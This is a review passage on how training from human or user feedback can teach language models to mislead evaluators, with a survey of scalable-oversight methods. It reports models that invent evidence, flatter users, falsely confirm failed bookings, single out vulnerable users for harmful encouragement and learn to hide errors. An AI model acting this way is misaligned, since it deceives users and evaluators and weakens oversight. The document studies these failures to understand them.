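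Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge what language models produced before and after training. They measured each output in three ways: whether it was correct, whether a person with limited time approved of it, and how it scored on the training reward, an automatic substitute for that person's judgment. They suspected that training on this reward would raise human approval without raising correctness.

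The study used two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a Python program. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. The study used small models with 7 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming.

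For the reading task, the researchers ran the training twice, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The general one had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI systems and pick the better reply.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people check programs. Because people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, the researchers based the training reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Passing these tests correlated with a person's judgement (0.59) nearly as strongly as another person's judgement did (0.63), and more strongly than the program's true correctness did (0.49).

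The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. The 10 programming evaluators were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. All earned more for correct judgements, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after training. The researchers had dropped 10 recruits from each group for poor work, carelessness or cheating, so the remaining evaluators were probably more careful than average.

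### More approval for wrong answers

Training barely changed correctness, which fell from about 52% to about 50% with the general reward. Approval rose in all three settings, and the evaluators made more mistakes.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
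| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase.

The first two rows also show where the extra approval went. Approval includes right and wrong outputs, while errors consist of approved wrong outputs and rejected right ones. If correctness stays the same, then:

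rise in approved wrong outputs = (rise in approval + rise in errors) / 2

For programming this gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, so wrong programs account for the whole rise in approval. With the task-specific reading reward, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approved right answers fell by 4.8. After that training, the evaluators judged fewer than half of the answers correctly.

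Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators in each setting made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain these results. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators (p = 0.049). Those evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

The evaluators' comments suggest how they were misled. The reading model invented evidence before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training, such as made-up statistics, was more convincing. The trained model also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from one answer to the other. The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed all the tests evaluators wrote. One wrong program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier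 version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was easier to read, and evaluators found the mistake.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the problems. Correctness rose, and evaluators approved far fewer of the wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards made the models misleading, and that reinforcement learning doesn't do this when the reward is right.

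### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that they had planned to build on this study but found serious problems in its code. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward a plausible argument but had no way to detect whether a quotation was real.

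The model in training didn't get much of the story either, because the software cut the text off after about 482 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it classified about 86 to 88% as lacking enough information to settle the question, so the model in training could usually only guess. When they repeated the original training, the resulting model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

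They then repaired one setting, the reading task with the general reward, by giving the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. Because Llama 2 can't take in such long texts, they switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and they also had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. (Their training curves show a rise from 36% to 70%. The lower starting point is below chance, possibly because unfinished answers counted as wrong.)

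Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody has tested whether the repaired model would mislead people. They also did not rerun the programming training or the training with the task-specific reward, although the reward model for the latter had the same blind spot. They had little computing power, and a single run took about three days on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

The missing human study matters because 28% of the repaired model's answers were still wrong, and those answers may have become more convincing. If evaluators approved 70.2% of them, the rate after the original training, they would accept a wrong answer in about 20% of all cases. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong, and if evaluators approved 46.7% of those, they accepted a wrong answer in about 24% of all cases. Training would therefore have reduced how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, even though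 the remaining errors were harder to catch.

### Withholding the story again

The repair changed the model and the prompts as well as the information, so Chandna and colleagues ran another test with the new model and prompts. As in the original study, they withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the full story.

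But unlike in the original study, the reward did not rise at the expense of accuracy. If the missing information had been entirely responsible for the original pattern, as they claimed, the pattern should have returned when they withheld the story. Either the new model or the new prompts must have helped to remove it, and they did not test which.

The test is also weak evidence about whether people would be misled. In the original study, accuracy started close to chance and fell by only about two points, so the difference between falling and staying flat is small. A change in how persuasive the wrong answers were would affect an evaluator more, and measuring that requires human judges. The test shows that a reward model without the story teaches a system almost nothing about which answer is right, but such a model could still be harmful.

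### How common such a teacher is

The critique first appeared on the forum LessWrong (2025), with a reply from the original researchers. They said they had withheld the passage on purpose, to represent people who don't have time to check a long article. They added that popular training software often shortens long texts, and that although the leading AI companies may be able to afford longer ones, many others can't. They still considered the deception unintended because they had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, but they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

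A reward model that can't see the story is an uninformed teacher, so the dispute is partly about how common such teachers are. The performance of the study's own evaluators partly supports the reply. They had the passage, but 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, and someone reading 250 words a minute would get through only a fifth of it in three minutes. Even before training, they were wrong 41 to 43% of the time, while guessing would have made them wrong 50% of the time.

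A hurried reader can still look up one suspicious quotation, but the reward model couldn't look up any because it didn't have the story. The human judgements for the task-specific reward model came from earlier debate experiments, which also had a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

Shortening the story for the model in training is harder to defend. The teacher's lack of time is no reason to keep the full text from the model. When the model can't find the right answer, it has little to learn except how to make a guess sound good, which most developers would treat as a bug.

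Readers of the original study also wouldn't have expected this. Wen and colleagues wrote that the misleading behaviour came from "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasted their work with studies that used deliberately flawed rewards. An appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model being trained, which did see part of the story. A reader could easily have taken both omissions as abbreviations.

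The two groups' results are more compatible than their conclusions. Accuracy improved when the reward reflected the right answer or the reward model had access to the story, but not when the reward model had no way to check the answer. How much this matters in practice depends on the task. The conversation often contains everything a reward model needs to judge a short chatbot answer, but a person who spends a few minutes judging a long research report or a coding agent's five-hour job is much closer to the teacher in the original study.

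The critique weakens the programming result less. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But the reward's main flaw was that it relied on a few easy tests, and the pilot study had shown that people do the same. Chandna and colleagues said in the forum version that they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened texts explained most of the programming effect. Still, the evidence comes from ten evaluators and a hand-written reward, so the result needs to be tested in a larger study with a reward model trained on people's judgements.

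### The GPT-4o rollback

The clearest case from a deployed system involves users' ratings rather than the judgements of paid annotators. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please its users. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

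The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

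This is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they contributed here. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, and neither account reports a test that removed only the ratings.

A small group of users tried OpenAI's update before the full release and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reaction. But if users tend to reward agreeable answers, a trial that measures whether users like the answers will have the same bias as the training.

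Some users who approved of these answers may enjoy a warm tone, while others might have taken back their thumbs-up after encouragement led them to a bad decision. OpenAI couldn't distinguish the two groups using the ratings alone.

### Finding the users who can be fooled

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user ratings would make a chatbot behave harmfully when some users reward harmful behaviour. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ratings from simulated users played by other language models, in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. They designed the simulated users to sometimes reward harmful behaviour. For example, a user who was tempted to take drugs approved of a chatbot that encouraged it. The model already had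 safety training and almost always behaved well at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme.

In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. That behavior is harder to detect, because users who decide not to book may never know that anything went wrong, whereas they would discover a false confirmation when they tried to travel.

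In another version of the conversations about personal problems, only 2% of the users were willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but made the model look safer on those tests.

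A short calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose a harmful answer gains g in reward from a vulnerable user and loses l with anyone else, and a share q of users are vulnerable. A chatbot that must treat everyone alike gains from the harmful answer only if:

q × g > (1 − q) × l

If 2% of users are vulnerable, a chatbot that tries to exploit every user benefits only if its gain from each vulnerable user is more than 49 times its loss from each other user. A chatbot that can reliably recognise the vulnerable users can avoid that loss by exploiting only them, so it benefits from any gain, however small.

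Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the system usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. This protects against the exploitation of weaknesses that few annotators have, but not of common ones, such as the preference for assertive answers that Hosking and colleagues found. The protection is also weaker when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because what they write gives the system clues about them.

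The experiment used only simulated users. Williams and colleagues argue that a study with real users would be expensive and possibly unethical, and that their result holds if even a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones. That is plausible, but simulated users may reveal their weaknesses more plainly than real people do. The researchers also cited the human study by Wen and colleagues in support of their results, but that support is weaker now that Carroll, one of Williams's co-authors, has helped to write the critique of it. However, Chandna and colleagues explicitly accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in deployed systems. Their doubts are about how much this happens with paid annotators.

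### Ratings that mean something else

More recent work on deployed chatbots has found less dramatic problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a method of the same name for improving chatbots in production. It reports that models trained to predict users' reactions at first seemed reliable, because their scores agreed closely with those of the developers' main preference model. But the developers decided that these models were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, partly because an experiment had failed.

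Users often gave no thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, then gave one later when they got a concrete answer. The models therefore favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when chatbots often thank people or wish them a good night, so these pleasantries got credit for what came before. The mix of ratings also differed between romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings by recognising the activity, without assessing the answer.

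This problem can arise even if none of these users misjudged anything. A person who doesn't rate a clarifying question may have found it sensible, but the learner treats the missing rating as a sign that the question was worse than the answer that followed. The developers now use the predicted reactions only as an extra score when they rank candidate answers for training.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on predictions of the "Love Reactions" that users give to a chatbot's messages. Over ten past updates, the predicted reaction rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. The paper still recommends separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the predicted reactions mainly capture a positive tone. So even a model that predicts users' reactions very well can be a poor guide to the quality of an answer.

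Users have some advantages over paid annotators. They know what they wanted, and they may eventually find out whether a program works or a flight has been booked, whereas an annotator usually moves on to the next answer. But users often rate answers before they find out. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should make a false booking confirmation less rewarding, but it could also reward a chatbot for influencing users over a longer period. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve. They tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but the training was too unstable to be a good test.

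## Whether a learner can correct for the teacher's mistakes

In the robot-hand example, the teacher approved of what looked like a grasp, but the clip actually showed a hand hovering in front of a ball, and ordinary RLHF credited the approval to the hovering. If the learner had an accurate model of the teacher's beliefs, it could credit the approval to grasping instead. Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback this way, and Lang and colleagues worked out how much a learner could infer by doing so.

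The invented numbers from that example show how the correction works. The teacher valued the hovering hand at 0.9 because they thought it 90% likely to be holding the ball. A learner that knows this can write:

0.9 × G(grasp) + 0.1 × G(hover) = 0.9

Other clips show real grasps, which this teacher always recognises, so the learner has already set G(grasp) to 1. The only value left for G(hover) is 0, which is correct, so the robot tries to grasp the ball.

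The learner doesn't need to know the teacher's belief exactly. If it assumed a belief of 80%, it would give hovering a value of 0.5, which is less than the 0.7 an attempted grasp earns. Any assumption between 67% and 100% would produce the right behaviour.

### What the feedback leaves open

The correction worked because the teacher also saw real grasps and recognised them. It can fail when two outcomes always look the same. Suppose a robot clears the kitchen counter, and the teacher thinks it 80% likely that the robot washed the dishes and 20% likely that it hid them in a cupboard. If a dirty counter is worth 0 and the teacher's comparisons show that they value a clear one at 5, then:

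0.8 × G(washed) + 0.2 × G(hidden) = 5

Values of 5 and 5 fit this equation, but so do 6 and 1, or 4 and 9. A learner that settled on 4 and 9 would train the robot to hide the dishes. More comparisons wouldn't help, because a teacher with any of these values would give the same answers.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the teacher follows the standard choice model with perceived returns, and that the learner has unlimited comparisons and knows the teacher's beliefs exactly. An alternative set of returns G̃ then fits the feedback if and only if:

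G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is the same harmless constant as before. B is the table of the teacher's beliefs, with a row for each thing they might see and a column for each behaviour that might have occurred. Its kernel, ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that leave every perceived return the same. In the kitchen example, adding 1 to the return for washing and subtracting 4 from the return for hiding is such a change, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.

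Γ adds up the rewards for the situations within a behaviour to give its return. The image of Γ, im Γ, is the set of all returns that some choice of rewards could produce. The symbol ∩ means that G′ must belong to both sets. Lang and colleagues call this overlap the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines every return up to the constant.

The restriction to im Γ can help a great deal, because behaviours that the teacher can't tell apart may share steps with behaviours that they can. In the NumPy example, a silent log means either that the agent installed NumPy quietly or that it installed Python and stopped. The return for stopping follows from three behaviours that the teacher can identify from the log:

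G(Python, then stop) = G(Python, then failed NumPy) − G(failed NumPy without Python) + G(nothing)

The learner also knows how the teacher values a silent log and how likely they think each explanation is, so it can work out the value of a quiet installation, which leaves no ambiguity.

In the CUDA example, a learner can know the teacher's beliefs exactly and still infer the wrong values. A successful installation looks the same to the teacher whether or not the agent used the command that discards error messages, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success. Both are worth 11, but if the teacher thinks the two commands are equally likely, the feedback also fits values of 1 for a success with normal logging and 21 for a success with discarded messages. A learner that chose those values would teach the agent to hide errors.

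### Four small tests

Lang and colleagues tested a belief-aware learner on simulated teachers in these two examples. In the table, suspicion is again the probability the teacher assigns to a hidden CUDA failure, and trust is the probability they assign to a quiet NumPy success when the log shows no message.

| Case | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware learner | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Tries and hides errors | Tries and hides errors | Tries and logs errors |
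| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Tries and logs errors | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Skips NumPy | Installs it quietly | Installs it quietly |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Installs it with a long log | Installs it quietly | Installs it quietly |

The belief-aware learner found the best behaviour in three of the four cases, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. The researchers attribute the CUDA success to luck, because ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases under their theory. In the NumPy cases, a learner that knows the teacher's exact beliefs has, in theory, enough information to succeed. The experiment therefore confirms the theory, but it doesn't show whether anyone could find out a real person's beliefs accurately enough.

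A teacher can also mistake success for failure. In the CUDA case that the learner got right, the suspicious teacher badly undervalues the best behaviour, so a developer who measured progress by the teacher's approval would conclude that the training had gone wrong.

When feedback leaves the teacher's values ambiguous, a belief-aware learner can do worse than ordinary RLHF. Suppose the teacher cares only about having a clear counter, so washing and hiding the dishes are each worth 5 to them, and a home-cooked meal is worth 7. Ordinary RLHF scores both ways of clearing the counter at 5 and correctly chooses the meal. A belief-aware learner that settled on 4 for washing and 9 for hiding would hide the dishes. Lang and colleagues describe a case of this form and suggest research on learners that choose safe values from those that fit the feedback, or that act cautiously when the right values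 remain uncertain. One cautious rule would give equal values to outcomes that look alike, but in this case it would produce the same result as ordinary RLHF.

### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

A teacher with several partial views may reveal more than a teacher with only one. In an example from Lang and colleagues, two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time, which is enough to remove the ambiguity. In the kitchen, washing dishes takes longer than hiding them. Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot washed the dishes during a short visit and a 95% chance that it did during a long one. If washing is worth 6 and hiding 1, the teacher values a clear counter at 3.5 after a short visit and 5.75 after a long one. The learner then has two equations, and only the values 6 and 1 satisfy both.

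For cases like this, where no ambiguity remains, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns:

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

The double bars denote the overall size of a list of numbers, and ρ limits the error in the assumed beliefs. Q depends on the teacher's beliefs and becomes large when they come close to leaving an ambiguity. The proof holds only if ρ is small enough. The bound also limits the error in the average return of every policy, which matters because training might otherwise select the policy that the learner misjudges most.

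The kitchen example shows why Q matters. In both rows of this table, the true value of washing is 6 and that of hiding is 1, and the learner overestimates one of the teacher's beliefs by ten percentage points.

| Teacher's belief in washing, after a short and a long visit | Learner's assumption | Inferred value of washing | Inferred value of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 95% | 60% and 95% | 6.07 | −0.36 |
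| 80% and 85% | 90% and 85% | 4.5 | 9.5 |

The error does little harm if the length of the visit strongly affects the teacher's belief, but if the length has hardly any effect, the same error makes hiding the dishes look better than washing them.

### Beliefs about features

No real teacher gives a probability to everything a robot or computer might have done. Lang and Forré think it is more realistic to model people as having beliefs about features, such as whether a program is secure. Their human belief model has four parts: a list of the features the teacher cares about, how strongly each behaviour really has them, how strongly the teacher believes it has them, and anything known in advance about how much the teacher likes each feature. The learner finds the weights on the believed features that explain the teacher's feedback, then applies those weights to the real features.

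In one of the paper's examples, a child named Alice scores four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories B and D contain only non-linear storytelling and moral lessons. If the weights of these two features are n and m, then n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, so n is 2 and m is −1. Story A's score then gives a weight of −2 for rule-breaking, and story C's gives a weight of 1 for scariness. If Alice cares about nothing else, these four scores are enough to predict her opinion of any story. Prior knowledge can replace some of the data. If the learner already knew that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons equally strongly, it wouldn't need story C.

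Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity. This is guaranteed if the real features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the teacher has believed they saw. In one example, an evaluator judges short programs and overlooks the only security vulnerability among them. The evaluator never believes they have seen a vulnerability, so their scores don't show how much they would mind one, and a learner could even conclude that they like vulnerabilities.

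Adding one program whose vulnerability the evaluator does notice makes the model complete. Suppose the evaluator gives 5 to a valid program and −15 to an otherwise identical one with a vulnerability they noticed. A vulnerability must then lower the score by 20, so the learner can correct the score of the program that fooled the evaluator from 5 to −15.

Teachers need to notice each kind of fault only some of the time. This is encouraging for factual errors, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study found a few even in assertive answers. But the learner also has to know which errors the teacher noticed. And if people never notice a fault, the learner can't learn how much they would mind it without other information about their values.

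### Letting an AI system stand in for the teacher

Nobody can list all the features a person cares about, but Lang and Forré show that a learner can sometimes use a broader belief model in place of the teacher's true one. The broader model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. If it is also complete, any weights that explain the teacher's feedback will give the correct returns. However, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so the teacher may have to judge a wider variety of examples.

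They suggest building the covering model from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots:

1. A capable model processes the full record of what the system did, and its internal activations serve as the real features.
2. A second version of the model processes what the teacher saw, and its activations serve as the features the teacher believes are present.
3. The learner finds weights on the second version's activations that predict the teacher's feedback.
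4. It applies the same weights to the first version's activations to score the system's work.

The method works only if a single linear formula can translate both sets of activations into the teacher's features, though the learner doesn't need to know the formula. As evidence that such a formula might exist, Lang and Forré point to sparse autoencoders, which use a linear map to turn a model's activations into concepts people can understand.

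The hard part is getting the second version to misunderstand things the way the teacher does, and Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal. If the teacher's only problem is a limited view, the same model can play both roles. It is given only the teacher's view while the learner fits the weights, and the full record when it scores the system. This is close to ordinary RLHF, and a developer could try it without a theory of the teacher's psychology.

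Restricting the model's view doesn't help when the teacher can read a flawed proof but can't assess it, because the model may still spot the flaw. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version. But a model that imitates a mistaken person may still represent the truth internally, and Lang and Forré cite evidence that activations sometimes reveal whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. An earlier version would make mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones as the teacher.

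Comparisons cause a further difficulty because they leave a constant undetermined, and that constant may no longer be harmless. In a foundation model, the total strength of the features varies between inputs, so a constant shift on the teacher's side may not stay constant when the learner scores the full record. Lang and Forré did not test the proposal, and they leave the question of how much this matters to experiments.

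### Telling aims from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot infer a teacher's beliefs and aims together from the teacher's judgements. Many combinations of aims and errors explain the same behaviour, and Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't identify the right one.

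Under the standard choice formula, a teacher with β = 2 who values a 1 unit more than b picks a 88% of the time. A teacher with β = −2 who values a 1 unit less than b also picks a 88% of the time, because a negative β means the teacher usually picks the option they like less. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two teachers. Ordinary RLHF avoids the second interpretation only because its designers assume that β is positive.

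Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help the learner choose between the two, since they differ only in a pair of minus signs, and it may even lead the learner to the wrong one. The shortest explanation for a teacher approving of the hovering hand is that they like to see a hand in front of a ball. The true explanation is longer because it includes both what the teacher wants and how the camera misled them. A learner could explain away every human error like this, by concluding that people want whatever they choose.

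The argument rules out inference without assumptions, as Lang and colleagues also put it, so the natural reply is to supply some. One plausible assumption is that people's judgements reflect their aims better when they know more of the facts. The earlier test for telling a mistake from a difference in taste relies on the same assumption. Strictly speaking, a teacher who withdraws their approval after seeing the robot from the side has only given the learner more behaviour to explain. One possible explanation is that the teacher likes hovering hands only when they see them from the front, but few people would take that seriously.

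The assumption doesn't settle cases like the safe bet, because someone who already knows the odds has no more facts to learn.

Researchers can also try to measure people's errors in tasks where people's aims are known, such as the delivery game. A learner would still have to assume that people make similar errors in tasks where their aims are unknown. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) reports that attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results.

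### How much a wrong model costs

The learner's model of the teacher will always be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much harm small errors do. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to describe exactly which errors each standard model can tolerate. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's aims from what they do rather than from comparisons, but the same question arises in RLHF, where the harm depends on the kind of error. A wrong β changes only the scale of the returns, whereas a wrong belief can reverse their ranking, as it did in the kitchen. A wrong β also does harm if teachers are more consistent about some kinds of task than others, because the learner then scales some differences in return more than others.

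Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small bias, if an adversary designs it, can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. They checked the theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

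The choice formula suggests one way a small bias could do so much damage. If β is 2, a teacher who picks a 99.9% of the time appears to value it at 3.45 more than b, and one who picks it 99.99% of the time appears to value it at 4.61 more. Less than a tenth of a percentage point therefore adds 1.15 to the inferred difference, whereas a whole percentage point adds only 0.02 when the teacher is evenly split. So the inferred values are least reliable for the pairs teachers seem most certain about.

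A mistaken teacher can still be informative if the learner understands the mistakes. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and had a learner infer their rewards from their behaviour. When the learner knew the kind of irrationality, some kinds made the inference more accurate and others less accurate. When the learner instead assumed that everyone followed the standard choice model with β at 10, accuracy fell by much more than it had varied between kinds of irrationality, both in randomly generated tasks and in a driving simulation.

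One of their examples is a short-sighted person on a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person looks no more than four steps ahead, so they see only the bottom reward and go there. A learner that assumes the standard model concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. A learner that knew how far the person looked ahead would infer nothing about the top reward from this choice.

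These results support modeling teachers better, but the simulated people each had a known and fixed kind of irrationality. Lindner and El-Assady argue that a realistic model has to vary with the person and the context, and change as people learn or get tired. They welcome B-Pref, a benchmark whose simulated teachers make mistakes, skip some comparisons and give too much weight to what they saw last, but point out that it isn't based on human data or on research into cognitive biases. Lang and colleagues also acknowledge that beliefs can differ between people. In the CUDA example, a learner that assumed the same average level of suspicion for a trusting teacher and a suspicious one would misinterpret both.

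As an alternative that relies less on psychology, Lang and colleagues mention combining many easily collected judgements from teachers with a partial view and a few harder-to-collect ones from teachers who see everything. For the robot hand, a second camera on one clip in a hundred would show how often teachers approve of a grasp that didn't happen. This works only if someone with the full view can judge the behaviour correctly.

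## Whether assistance gives the teacher enough understanding

A second camera helps a teacher who can't see enough of what the robot did. A teacher who has read every line of a proof and still can't tell whether it is right needs a different kind of help, which researchers hope AI systems can provide. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help people supervise work they could not judge well unaided.

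### Critics, debates and smaller questions

The simplest helper is a critic, an AI system that points out possible flaws for the teacher to check. Huang and colleagues' specialists became far more accurate as they weighed evidence from AI checkers, which shows how much a critic might help.

In the robot-hand example, a critic might point out a gap between the fingers and the ball. Suppose it objects to 80% of hovering clips and, wrongly, to 10% of real grasps, and the teacher knows both rates. The teacher at first thinks a hovering hand is 90% likely to be holding the ball. An objection lowers this to:

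(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 53%

If there is no objection, the teacher's belief rises to 98%, so hovering is worth 0.62 to the teacher on average. An attempted grasp earns 0.7, so the robot goes for the ball. But if the critic wrongly objected to half of all real grasps, hovering would be worth 0.87 and the robot would keep hovering. A critic that often raises false alarms is little use unless the teacher can check its objections.

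In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to decide who is right about the point in dispute, without having to find the mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed the method in 2018, assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The third approach breaks a task into parts that a person can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises iterated amplification as combining the answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question. But small errors add up. If a person judges each part correctly 99% of the time and their errors are independent, they will get all 20 parts of a program right 82% of the time, but all 200 claims in a long report right only 13% of the time.

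### How researchers measure the benefit

Help on tasks beyond human ability is hard to test because nobody can mark the results. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, adopted a design called "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers choose a task that an AI system can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people work with the AI, and the experts only mark the results at the end. For example, people without medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a chatbot, and doctors would grade it. Many studies replace the experts with questions that have known answers.

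People with AI assistance should do better than either they or the AI would alone. If they only match the AI, a developer could collect its judgments directly and get equally accurate labels.

Bowman and colleagues had people answer 100 exam questions, or 100 questions about stories they had no time to read in full, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers left out one from each group for doing too well unaided.

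People can beat the AI in such a test without being able to judge its answers. Suppose someone knows the answers to a share k of the questions and accepts the AI's answer to the rest. If the AI is right with probability m on both kinds of question, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m

Suppose an AI answers 60% of questions correctly, and a person using it corrects 20% of its mistakes and accepts the rest of its answers. The person scores 68%, 8 points more than the AI alone. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95% and the person still corrects 20% of its mistakes, that advantage shrinks to 1 point.

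In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suspected that some of the earlier success came from people who either knew the answer or deferred to the assistant. They reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer an exam question correctly if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant. That fits this explanation, though people may also have talked longer about harder questions. The explanation doesn't account for the gains on the story questions, for which people could look things up in the text.

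### Critiques, advice and evidence

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the faults in short summaries. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. People who saw up to eight AI-written critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw none. The share of their criticisms that were valid barely changed (71% with help and 73% without), so people weren't accepting whatever the AI suggested. The researchers had first tried having people compare answers but found that task harder to work with, so the experiment doesn't measure how much critiques improve preference comparisons.

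McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested a critic called CriticGPT. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

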